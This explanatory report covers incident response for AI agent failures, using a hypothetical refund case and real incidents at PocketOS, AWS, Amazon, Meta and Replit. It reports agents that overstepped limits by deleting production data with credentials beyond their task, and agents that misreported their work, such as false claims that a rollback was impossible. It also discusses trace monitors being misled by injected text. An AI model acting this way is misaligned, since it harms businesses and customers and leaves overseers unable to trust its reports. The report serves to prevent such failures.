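# How companies respond to AI agent failures and share what they learn

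## What is an agent failure, and why does ordinary incident response not fit it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools in a loop, with little step-by-step instruction from a person. Companies use agents to change code, adjust infrastructure, update customer records and make payments. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, builds its prompts, runs the actions it requests and returns the results. A tool call is a single request to outside software, such as a database query or a payment. A trajectory is the whole sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results in one run. In many companies, a platform team runs the shared infrastructure, tools and permissions on which other teams build their agents.

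Use of agents is growing faster than the means to govern them. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) cites Deloitte figures showing that 74% of organisations expect to use agents at least moderately by 2027, while 21% claim to have mature governance for them.

In a hypothetical agent failure, a retailer's customer service team uses an agent for routine requests.

1. A member of staff asks the agent to refund 40 late orders.
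2. The agent lists the 40 orders.
3. It sends the batch to a shared payment tool, which the platform team runs.
4. The tool times out after paying 12 customers.
5. The agent proceeds as if the tool had paid nobody, and does not check the ledger.
6. It resends all 40 refunds.
7. The tool pays all 40.
8. The agent reports "40 refunds complete".

Twelve customers now have two refunds each, so the company has made 52 payments instead of the 40 it owed, and no alert has gone off. The problem started with the timeout, which means only that no answer arrived in time. The tool may already have done some or all of the work by then.

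### What counts as an incident

A useful definition of an agent incident is broad, covering any event in which an agent's action or failure to act causes harm or disruption. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, if the payment tool had timed out before paying anyone, the resend at step 6 would have been correct by luck. The agent would have behaved just as unsafely, but the accounts would have shown no sign of it.

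The standard security definition is narrower. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3. It uses the definition in federal law, under which an incident is an occurrence that jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority", or one that violates law or security policy. All seven of the guide's examples involve an attacker. The refund agent had authority for every payment it made, the ledger recorded all 52 of them correctly, and no system went down. The case would count as a policy violation only if the company had a written policy against those payments.

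Newer, AI-specific definitions differ in scope. Meghnagi and colleagues, consultants at Deloitte Italy, require an attack by AI-specific means, which excludes accidents. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), covers any AI behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what an organisation or society will tolerate. The double refunds fit that definition. Japan AISI adds that many AI incidents first appear as ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and that only later analysis links them to the AI system. The people who first handle such an incident may therefore not know that it is an AI incident.

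### Who responds, and in what order

Two groups usually share the work. On-call engineers keep services running. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of its book *Site Reliability Engineering*, gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. These times follow from availability targets. A service with a 99.99% target can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so someone has to react within minutes. The engineer acknowledges the alert, judges how serious it is, works on a repair and calls in other teams if needed. Google found that an incident takes about six hours on average, including the analysis, repair and write-up, so it sets a limit of two per 12-hour shift. The chapter grew out of a 2015 article and predates AI agents, but the book's current edition adds material on the impact of AI.

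Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) explains that an on-call engineer who faces a bad software change reverts it first and investigates afterwards, because nobody is working against the repair. Security responders work in the opposite order when they suspect an intrusion, because an attacker who notices the response can go quiet and keep a hidden foothold, or destroy systems before leaving. The book therefore recommends a full investigation before any repair, and counts taking systems offline too early among the common mistakes.

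Neither habit suits an agent very well. The refund case involves no hidden attacker, so stopping the agent at once makes sense. But unlike a crashed server, an agent that loses access to one tool may go on pursuing its goal through another, and a hasty restart may erase the only record of what happened. Microsoft, in a security blog post on AI incidents, puts containment first and runs the investigation in parallel. That is sound advice for an accident, but it is hard to reconcile with Google's rule if an attacker has planted instructions in, say, a customer's complaint. In the first minutes, a responder may have no way to know whether the failure is an accident or an attack.

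The two groups can share one structure. Google, for example, uses the same framework for outages and intrusions. According to Google's *Incident Response*, the framework is based on the Incident Command System, which firefighters established in 1968 to manage wildfires. The person who declares the incident becomes its commander, and an operations lead directs the technical work.

### The ordinary response cycle

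Both groups move through the same broad stages: prepare, detect, contain, recover, learn. The 2012 version of the NIST guide drew them as a loop of four phases, with a formal review at the end that fed the next round of preparation. Nelson and colleagues replaced the loop with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework:

- Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, including policies, inventories of systems, backups and logs.
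- Detect covers monitoring and the decision to declare an incident.
- Respond covers analysis, communication and containment, which means stopping further harm, if need be before anyone knows the cause.
- Recover covers the return to normal operation.

Learning now takes place throughout incident response, not only at the end. Lessons from every function feed into a standing Improvement category, and from there back into all the others. Nelson and colleagues attribute the change to how incidents have changed since 2012. Incidents were fairly rare then, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Now they are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so lessons held until the closing review may come too late to help.

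The guide also no longer gives detailed instructions, because techniques change too fast for a fixed document. It lists outcomes that an organisation should reach and leaves the methods to other material. Japan AISI points out that the guide was not written with AI in mind.

Even if the company prepared well, its response to the refund case stalls at the second stage, detection, because no event looks abnormal enough to examine. The company can't contain a failure it hasn't detected. Recovery is also awkward, because a backup can restore a deleted table but not the refunded money, which the company can only get back by asking 12 customers to return it.

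### The blameless postmortem

The learning stage usually produces a postmortem, a written review of the incident. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, it records what happened, the impact, the steps people took, the root cause or causes, and the follow-up work meant to prevent a repeat. Google's teams commonly write one after user-visible downtime, any data loss, an intervention by the on-call engineer, a slow resolution, or a monitoring failure, which usually means a person found the problem by hand. Only the last of these triggers clearly fits the double refunds, and it applies only once somebody has noticed them.

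A blameless postmortem looks for causes without blaming any person or team. Its writers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The idea comes from healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal. Postmortems avoid blame because people who expect punishment keep problems to themselves. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team then shares it with the widest audience that could benefit. Google credits the practice with fewer outages, and its later workbook chapter, *Postmortem Culture*, also says that it makes systems more reliable. Both statements are Google's judgement of its own methods.

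A blameless review needs some care when software took the action. Blaming the model ends the inquiry as effectively as blaming a clerk would, because nobody goes on to ask why the payment tool accepted the same 12 refunds twice. Yet "the model made a mistake" can pass for a blameless finding because it hurts nobody's feelings. Google favors blameless reviews because a company cannot fix people but can fix the systems around them. Much the same applies to a model that an outside provider trains. The review must also avoid blaming the people who worded the request and granted the agent its permissions, or they will not talk freely.

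### What is different about agents

Ordinary monitoring would have found nothing wrong in the refund case. The credentials were valid, the requests were well formed, and the final message was accurate about the second batch. Traditional security monitoring covers network traffic, logins, file changes and running processes. Meghnagi and colleagues describe an attacker who talks a chatbot into revealing another user's data, which appears on the network as one more request with a normal success code. They write about attacks, but the problem also applies to accidents, which have no intruder to leave other signs. Microsoft warns that companies without signals designed for AI may first learn of an incident from social media or customer complaints, but customers who have received two refunds have little reason to complain.

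An agent failure is also harder to reproduce. A simple script could make the same mistake, but an engineer could find the line that resends the batch and watch it do so again. Microsoft notes that a model may respond differently to the same prompt the next day. Suppose that the refund agent checks the ledger in nine runs out of ten. With nothing repaired, a single rerun would still have a 90% chance of being clean, and ten reruns would all be clean about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). The conditions have also changed, since the ledger now holds the first 12 payments and the tool may no longer be slow. Meghnagi and colleagues conclude that investigators must rely mainly on reconstructing the run from its stored record, or trace, and much less on running the system again.

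An agent can also finish doing damage before anyone can respond. All eight steps of the refund case could be over in a minute or two, so an engineer who meets the five-minute standard would arrive after the money has left. Microsoft makes the same point about content, warning that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets a target of at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. That helps with a fault that keeps doing damage for hours, but not with a run that ends before anyone declares an incident. Limits on such a run have to be in place before it starts.

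Permissions cause a separate difficulty. The agent pays refunds with credentials that the platform team issued, and those credentials cover any refund, including one that nobody is owed. An access log would list 52 permitted payments. Microsoft (2026) therefore widens the investigation of agents to cover which ones a company has deployed, how it configured them, what data they may access and whether they used that authority as expected. A list of permissions is not enough to judge whether the use was expected, because that depends on the purpose of the task. Meghnagi and colleagues add that responders should ask what the agent could have reached, as well as what it did. This can be hard to determine when agents call other agents and pass their permissions along.

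Finally, a failure may have causes in several places. Investigators of complex failures use the term "contributing factors" for conditions without which an incident would have been less likely or less harmful. The refund case could have at least five such factors.

| Where it lies | A possible contributing factor | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its output treated the timeout as proof that no payment had gone through | The outside provider, or the team that chose the model |
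| Harness | It passed on a bare timeout, with no rule to check before resending | The team that built the agent |
| Tool | It accepted repeated refunds and gave no count of finished payments | The platform team |
| Data | The order list did not show which refunds had already gone out | The owners of the order records |
| Instructions | The request did not mention checking the ledger or stopping on an error | The staff who wrote it |

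A change in any one row might have prevented the double payments, but a different party is responsible for each row. Japan AISI gives its own invented example of where this can lead. A planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and ships goods from a warehouse in the middle of the night. The AI developer says the model is normal, the service provider says the command was unexpected, and the company that used the agent never learns the cause. Microsoft advises teams to expect some of this ambiguity, since an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect, and not to delay the response until they are certain.

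How much of this is new is debatable. Large software systems had partial failures and interacting causes long before agents, and Google's description of the postmortem already allows for several root causes. It is harder to find older software that combines non-repeatable behaviour with broad delegated authority. The guidance is professional judgement from a software vendor, a consultancy and a government institute, and it does not compare how teams fared with and without the changes it recommends.

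### What carries over unchanged

These organisations all propose building on existing incident response. Japan AISI presents its framework as an extension, and Meghnagi and colleagues say there is no need to rebuild a programme from scratch. Microsoft names four fundamentals that transfer "without modification": clear ownership, containment before investigation, escalation without fear of blame, and communication that states what responders know and what they are doing.

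Escalation matters more than usual when a failure looks like success, because the first sign may be a small oddity that one person notices. An accountant who sees that a customer received two refunds should be able to report it without first proving that an agent was responsible. Microsoft argues that a false alarm does little harm, while reporting a real failure late can do a great deal.

Preparation for ordinary incidents also applies to agent failures. Nelson and colleagues ask organisations to keep current inventories of their systems, decide in advance what qualifies as an incident, and give named people the authority to act. Meghnagi and colleagues identify at least four natural owners of an AI incident: the security operations centre, the AI platform team, the application's owner, and the privacy or legal office. They warn that if nobody has settled who leads, no one responds. Google's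 remedy is for one person to announce that an incident is under way and that they are in command, so the other teams know whom to call.

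## What happened in the best-documented company incidents?

Most of what outsiders know about AI agent incidents comes from people or companies with a stake in the explanation, such as a founder who lost his data or the vendor that hosted it. Five cases from July 2025 to April 2026 are documented well enough to compare, although the Meta case only barely is.

### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

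PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database, the live one that customers depend on, with a cloud provider called Railway. On Saturday, April 25, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, published a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway published its own account the following Tuesday. These two accounts are the best guide to the basic facts, because press versions contradict them. Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", which makes it Friday, April 24. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) dates it to Saturday and describes the coding tool as Railway's, when it comes from a separate company, Cursor. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes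 PocketOS as using the agent on live infrastructure, but Crane wrote that the agent was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes.

The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task. According to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), which retells Crane's post at length, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database's files. The volume held production data, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands, and nine seconds later the database and its backups were gone.

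Railway's API accepted the request because the agent used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane said nothing had warned his team that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the token covered the whole account, the broadest scope available. He says narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating a token did not make that choice obvious.

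That answers only part of the complaint. A writer at The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, went through the same steps and found that even the narrowest token allows any action within one environment. A script that changes domains in production would need a token that can also delete production volumes.

PocketOS noticed quickly, and within 10 minutes Crane was publicly appealing to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. By then the deletion was already complete, and recovery ran into Sunday. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental desks whose staff had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could get the data back.

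The data could be recovered because Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disasters, but the deletion had made backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Leib reports that Crane and Cooper agree that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Most of the delay seems to have been spent finding out that a usable copy existed.

The two sides explain the cause differently. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. Cooper said a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token called an old part of the API that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. The Daily WTF also blames PocketOS for leaving a powerful key in plain text and relying on one provider for both hosting and backups. These explanations are compatible, and together they list several contributing factors.

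Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and its reply made the story famous. The reply listed the rules the agent had broken and described the deletion as a guess that only staging would be affected. Crane treated this as the agent's own account of its actions. The Daily WTF makes the strong objection that a language model produces plausible text from whatever is in its context, which included the rules. The reply is therefore poor evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, though it is decent evidence that the agent's instructions banned destructive actions. Crane says that ban matches Cursor's published wording and PocketOS's own project rules.

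Railway's main change was a small one to its API. The dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could undo the deletion, but the API deleted them immediately. *Changelog #0288* announces the same delay for the API. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, and will reconsider how it presents token scopes. His claim that the issue "can't happen moving forward" is fair for instant deletion of a volume, but an account-wide token still allows plenty of other damage.

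The dashboard delay also means that Railway had recognised the danger of accidental deletion before April. It had applied the delay to deletions people made in the dashboard, but not to deletions requested by programs.

### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI had played a part in an outage two months earlier. The outage affected Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use to track their spending. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro then chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, places the outage in one region of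 mainland China and dates it only to mid-December.

A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without human intervention, according to OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*. The employee said there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon responded the next day and blamed user error, saying a role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on) had been misconfigured. It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool, with or without AI, or through manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted, and said the claim of a second AWS event was "entirely false".

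The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The newspaper's sources describe what the agent did, and Amazon describes the permission that let it happen. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. The remaining disputes are whether there was a second outage and whether an agent's choice of a destructive step counts as a cause when its permissions allowed it.

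Amazon's statement did not explain how staff noticed the fault or restored the service. Amazon said it had added numerous safeguards and named one, mandatory peer review for production access. TechTarget concludes that Amazon's own Kiro users had not always had a colleague check the AI's output. Peer review makes sense on either account of the incident, because a second person might catch an overly broad role or a plan to delete an environment.

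### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

The next Amazon case involved its shopping site, which is separate from AWS. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) counts four high-severity incidents in a single week. Internal documents reported by Business Insider and summarised by NDTV describe two of them. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On March 5, it lost 6.3 million orders. During the March 5 outage, customers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

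On March 10, Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many things at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) also quotes the note as listing "novel GenAI usage" without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

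The newspaper also reported a new rule. As The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes it, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

Amazon rejected most of this on March 11, three weeks after its Cost Explorer statement. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) found this pattern telling. Amazon said that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the outage that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said it had fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance. It also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false.

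It is not entirely clear what kind of tool was involved. Roytburg quotes Amazon as saying that "an agent" drew the advice from the wiki, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* uses "an AI agent", but Amazon's page uses "an AI tool". This matters because an assistant that answers one question would need different fixes from an agent that searches company documents by itself.

Amazon did tighten its rules. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a 90-day period of stricter review for critical changes to about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. According to NDTV, engineers must get two people to review a change, document it in an internal approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. As described, these rules apply whether or not AI helped to write the change. Amazon could then truthfully deny having an approval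 rule aimed at AI while requiring more approvals overall. This does not fully explain the reported sign-off rule. Perhaps Treadwell, the senior vice president who wrote to staff about the meeting, proposed the rule and Amazon dropped it, but that is a guess.

The internal documents also suggest that AI may not have been behind the worst of the losses. They name Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, as one trigger of the March 2 outage, but attribute the March 5 outage to a production change that someone deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. If that is right, Amazon lost more than 50 times as many orders in the March 5 outage, which had no reported AI link, as it did on March 2.

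### Meta, March 2026

Meta's incident resembles the wiki case. An engineer followed an agent's advice, and this exposed sensitive user data to employees not authorised to see it. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* briefly recounts the incident and attributes it to human error, in contrast with the PocketOS incident, in which the agent acted by itself.

At PocketOS, a narrower token or a slower deletion could have blocked the agent. Tighter limits on the agent's tools would not have prevented the Meta incident, because the agent gave bad advice, which requires no special permission, and a person acted on it using their own access. Having someone check the advice or review the change before it took effect might have worked.

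These cases are also easy to miss when counting agent failures. An access log would show an engineer making a change, and the advice behind it would be known only if someone had kept the conversation or asked about it.

### Replit, July 2025

The oldest case involves Replit, a company whose agent builds and runs software for its users. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying the agent on his own project. Fortune (2025) reports, based on his posts, that it made unauthorised changes to live infrastructure and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze" that was meant to prevent any change to production systems but had not removed the agent's ability to change the live database.

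When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced an apology much like the one in the PocketOS case, including a statement that it had panicked. It also told him that he could not roll back the database. HackerNoon, a weaker source than the others here, reports that this was untrue.

In a smaller case from early 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website when he realised it was destroying the live site, including a database with years of course data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. AWS support helped him restore the data. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent both make and execute the changes, which removed the checks that should have stopped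 it.

In all three deletions, the data turned out to be recoverable. The first information about recovery was wrong at PocketOS because of a misleading interface, and at Replit because of the agent's own output. Responders should ask the hosting provider's engineers about hidden copies before spending a day on manual reconstruction, and should verify any statement an agent makes about backups.

### Was it "user error" or "AI error"?

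Amazon attributed both of its incidents to "user error", while Cooper blamed a rogue AI. GeekWire said the Cost Explorer story raised a wider question of who, or what, is responsible when an agent causes damage. For a team trying to prevent the next incident, it is more useful to judge each label by the repairs it leads people to consider.

| Incident | Repairs that "user error" suggests | Repairs that "AI error" suggests | What either label can hide |
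|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Keep powerful tokens out of ordinary files | Use a better model or stricter instructions | The API deleted data at once, with no undo |
| Cost Explorer | Correct the role and review who has access | Limit what Kiro may do without approval | One role was enough to interrupt a service |
| Amazon's wiki advice | Teach engineers to check what a tool tells them | Improve how the tool uses old documents | Nobody had updated the wiki, and one mistake spread widely |

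There is a good argument for "user error", because a tired engineer or a faulty script with the same overly broad role could also have deleted the environment. Crane's experience also favours fixing permissions first, since neither his expensive model nor its explicit safety rules protected him.

The weakness of the "user error" argument is its assumption that all users of a permission are equally likely to misuse it. Cloud systems have long been built on the idea that anyone with a valid credential intends what they request. The Daily WTF relies on that idea when it doubts Crane's demand for an extra confirmation before an API deletes anything, noting that most cloud providers require none. The idea is less reliable with an agent. The PocketOS token was valid, but no person had intended the deletion. Abdelwahab makes much the same point on Railway's behalf, arguing that a person who types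 a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Calling the incident user error correctly identifies the overly broad permission but doesn't explain why such permissions have become a more urgent problem. They may do no harm for years, until a company connects an agent that acts quickly and tries unusual routes.

The label "AI error" has the opposite fault. It draws attention away from ordinary controls that failed, as in the refund case, and encourages special rules for AI-assisted work. A rule that covered only AI-assisted changes would not have prevented Amazon's March 5 outage, by far the larger of the two outages, because a person skipped the approval process.

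The companies' repairs and explanations are more informative than the causes they named, because in each case one or the other went at least partly beyond that cause. Cooper blamed a customer's AI, but Railway then changed its own API. Amazon blamed a user's access settings in December, then required peer review, which can catch a bad plan from a person or an agent. In its March statement, Amazon called the wiki incident's cause "unrelated to AI", but it also described bad advice from an AI tool as part of what happened and admitted that its systems had let one mistake spread further than it should have.

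The labels make more sense as claims about who was responsible. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and Railway markets its platform to people who build with agents. Crane had hired lawyers by the time he finished his post, and he left the model's share of the blame for a later article. These circumstances help explain why each of them stressed the part that someone else controlled, but they don't make the statements false.

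The choice of label also affects who can find the incident later. The AI Incident Database includes Amazon's denial in its description of the Cost Explorer case, but an automated classifier listed AI as the main cause. Someone at another company searching for access-control failures could therefore miss the case. An Amazon engineer searching internal reviews for problems with Kiro could also miss it, if those reviews follow the company's public wording. Listing contributing factors would avoid this, because the incident could appear under both the access role and the agent's action.

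### Which incidents never become public?

These cases became public because individuals disclosed them, not through a routine reporting system. Crane, Lemkin and Grigorev each wrote about their own losses. Amazon's cases came out because employees talked to reporters or passed on internal documents. Without those employees, the Cost Explorer outage would probably have stayed inside the company, since Amazon says no customer had enquired about it.

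A more complete account of that outage exists, but outsiders have only the press reports and a short rebuttal. The Decoder mentions an internal postmortem, and Amazon says it reviews incidents through a process called Correction of Error, regardless of their effect on customers.

This skews the sample toward failures that customers can see and headlines can easily describe, such as deleted databases and broken checkouts, and away from less visible ones, such as a batch of duplicate refunds or the gradual corruption of customer records. Coding agents dominate, perhaps because engineers adopted them early and like to write about their tools. Incidents at small companies become public when a founder is angry enough to post about them, and those at large companies when staff leak them. A medium-sized insurer whose agent mishandled some claims has little reason to tell anyone.

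Public accounts of near misses are rarer still. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but would have brought down CodeRabbit's production database if someone hadn't caught it before release. His account is a useful warning about code that passes a quick review, but it is public only because a reporter happened to ask.

Several people say there are many more incidents like these. In *Poll*, the software engineer Herb Sutter writes that he regularly hears from different companies about agents that delete production data or act after being told not to. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that many more incidents are happening quietly. Both may well be right, but neither gives a count, and Rose's employer sells protection.

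Public databases do not solve the problem, because they depend heavily on the same coverage. The AI Incident Database created its Cost Explorer entry on April 5, 2026, almost four months after the outage. The entry lists five reports, which can look like broad confirmation, but three are news stories that repeat the Financial Times and a fourth is Amazon's rebuttal. Nearly everything in the five reports comes from the newspaper's sources or Amazon's reply.

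The sample is therefore useful for learning how an agent failure can unfold, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often failures happen. Nobody outside these companies knows how many agent runs ended without trouble or how many failures were never disclosed. These cases also don't establish that agents mostly fail by deleting things, or that lost data is usually recovered.

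## How does a team notice that an agent has failed, and stop it?

PocketOS learned of the deletion within minutes because its product stopped working. The duplicate refunds broke nothing, so the company that issued them would find them only by checking the right records.

### Signals of a failure

Tool errors are the easiest signal to collect, because the harness already receives every timeout, refused permission and rejected request. A single timeout is too common to justify alerting anyone, but what the agent does next can be more informative. For example, resending a payment after a timeout without checking the ledger is rare enough to justify holding the payment for a person to review. But error counts can't reveal a failure in which every call succeeds, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

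A team can notice some failures by monitoring an agent's tool calls. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends recording what each deployed agent normally does: which tools it calls, how often, with what arguments and at what cost. The company then sets alerts for departures from that baseline, such as a burst of deletions, data going to an unfamiliar destination, or an agent stuck in a loop. Because an agent's work varies, a legitimate new task can trigger an alert. The alerts can also miss a failure that fits the baseline, such as an ordinary-looking batch of 40 refunds that includes 12 customers who already have their money.

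The best signal in the refund case is a mismatch between the agent's report and the system of record, the database that a company treats as the truth. The agent reported 40 refunds, but the ledger shows 52 payments. A short program could compare the two after every run, so the team would not have to rely on the agent's report alone. But someone must first define the correct outcome, which is easy for refunds and hard for a request such as "tidy up these customer records". The team would also find the error only after the money had been paid.

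Companies can make a coarser version of this check by watching business results. Microsoft's training module *Establish incident response and post-mortem processes* describes an alert on the share of customers who complete checkout at an invented retailer, Adventure Works. The share drops from 94% to 79%, and monitoring detects the drop within two minutes. Twelve duplicate refunds would not be noticeable in a figure like that.

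In automated trace review, a second language model reads the record of a run and judges whether something went wrong. It can catch failures that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an agent ignoring part of its instructions. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends such classifiers alongside human review of flagged runs and of a sample of high-risk operations. It also warns that the monitoring models need their own security controls. Text that misled the agent may also mislead the model reviewing the run.

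Reports from people are slow, but they can reveal failures the company didn't anticipate. CoSAI recommends open channels for staff reports, customer complaints and alerts from vendors. Failures can still go unreported for a long time. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One case went undetected for months.

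### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when failures are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and 20 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 18 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones each day.

- It catches 18 of the 20 harmful runs and misses two.
- It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,980 harmless runs.
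- Staff therefore receive about 1,018 alerts, of which 18 are real. That is 1.8%, or one in 57.

The share of alerts that are real is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of runs that are harmful (0.0002), *s* is the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches (0.9), and *f* is the share of harmless runs that it flags (0.01). Because *p* is so small, *f* matters far more than *s*. A monitor that caught every harmful run but still flagged 1% of harmless ones would add only two real alerts a day. For half of the alerts to be real with *s* at 0.9, the monitor could flag only about one harmless run in 5,500.

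If each alert takes five minutes to review, 1,018 alerts take 85 hours, or nearly five hours for each real failure. Reviewing them all in one day would take 11 people working full days without breaks. People who see 56 false alerts for every real one are also likely to start dismissing alerts without much thought, so the true detection rate would probably fall below 90%.

A company can change the threshold, add a second check, or watch fewer runs. The invented figures below illustrate the drawbacks of each choice.

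| Approach | Real alerts | False alerts | Harmful runs missed | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 18 | 1,000 | 2 | 85 hours |
| Stricter threshold (catches 60%, flags 0.05%) | 12 | 50 | 8 | 5 hours |
| Second check on each alert (keeps 90% of real ones, clears 95% of false ones) | 16 | 50 | 4 | 5.5 hours |
| Original monitor, only on the 2,000 runs that move money or delete data (10 of them harmful) | 9 | 20 | 11 | 2.5 hours |

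The second check adds a lot for its cost if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, as the calculation assumes, but two language models reading the same trace may well misjudge the same runs. The method in the last row misses more than half of the harmful runs, but it focuses on the ones that are hardest to put right. A company could reasonably combine it with a cheap ledger comparison for everything else.

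The threshold should also depend on what an alert triggers. Alerts that wake an engineer have to be right fairly often, but a thousand false alarms a day are acceptable if each one holds a run for a minute while a program compares it with the ledger, because this delays only 1% of the work.

### How serious is it?

Once a person confirms a failure, its severity level tells everyone how fast to move. Microsoft gives Adventure Works four levels:

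| Level | Examples | First response | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Customers can't log in or check out, or customer data is lost | Within 5 minutes, paging everyone on call | Every 30 minutes |
| P2 | Completed checkouts fall by 10–50%, or agents are wrong more than 10% of the time | Within 30 minutes | Every 2 hours |
| P3 | One agent is slow or performs badly, but checkout works | Next business day | Daily |
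| P4 | A warning sign that has not yet affected customers | During business hours | Weekly |

The on-call engineer picks the severity level by asking how many customers are affected, whether the fault blocks them completely, whether the company is losing revenue and whether the problem is growing. When unsure, the engineer should choose the higher level and lower it later if needed.

These levels suit outages better than agent mistakes. The duplicate refunds left checkout working, which points to P3 and a response the next day. But 12 of the 52 payments (23%) were wrong, which points to P2. Neither rating considers whether the agent is still running or whether anyone can reverse its actions, which matter most for an agent. A company could add a rule that any failing agent still taking irreversible actions counts as P1 until someone pauses it. The engineer can then rate the damage calmly.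 The rule must cover only confirmed failures, because treating all 1,018 daily alerts as P1 would keep everyone on call awake all night.

### Who may stop an agent?

CoSAI divides responsibility by task. The incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, while an AI engineer does the work. Legal staff only need to be told of an incident, but the commander should consult them about taking a model offline. This process makes sense for a model that serves thousands of customers, but it is much too slow for stopping a single run that is paying out money.

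In a fictional example from Microsoft, a new version of a pricing model breaks payments at a company called Adventure Works. The engineer on call finds the cause in 18 minutes, and going back to the old version takes less than five. But the commander isn't sure who may order that, so the review afterwards calls for written instructions on who has the authority. A real company could easily have the same gap, because teams often know how to undo a software release but have never discussed undoing a model change.

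Stopping an agent is harder when the team that notices the problem doesn't own the agent. The platform team may see odd traffic on the payment tool at 3 a.m., while the customer service team that owns the refund agent is asleep. The platform team can stop the agent because it controls the tool and the credentials, but the company should decide beforehand whether that team is allowed to.

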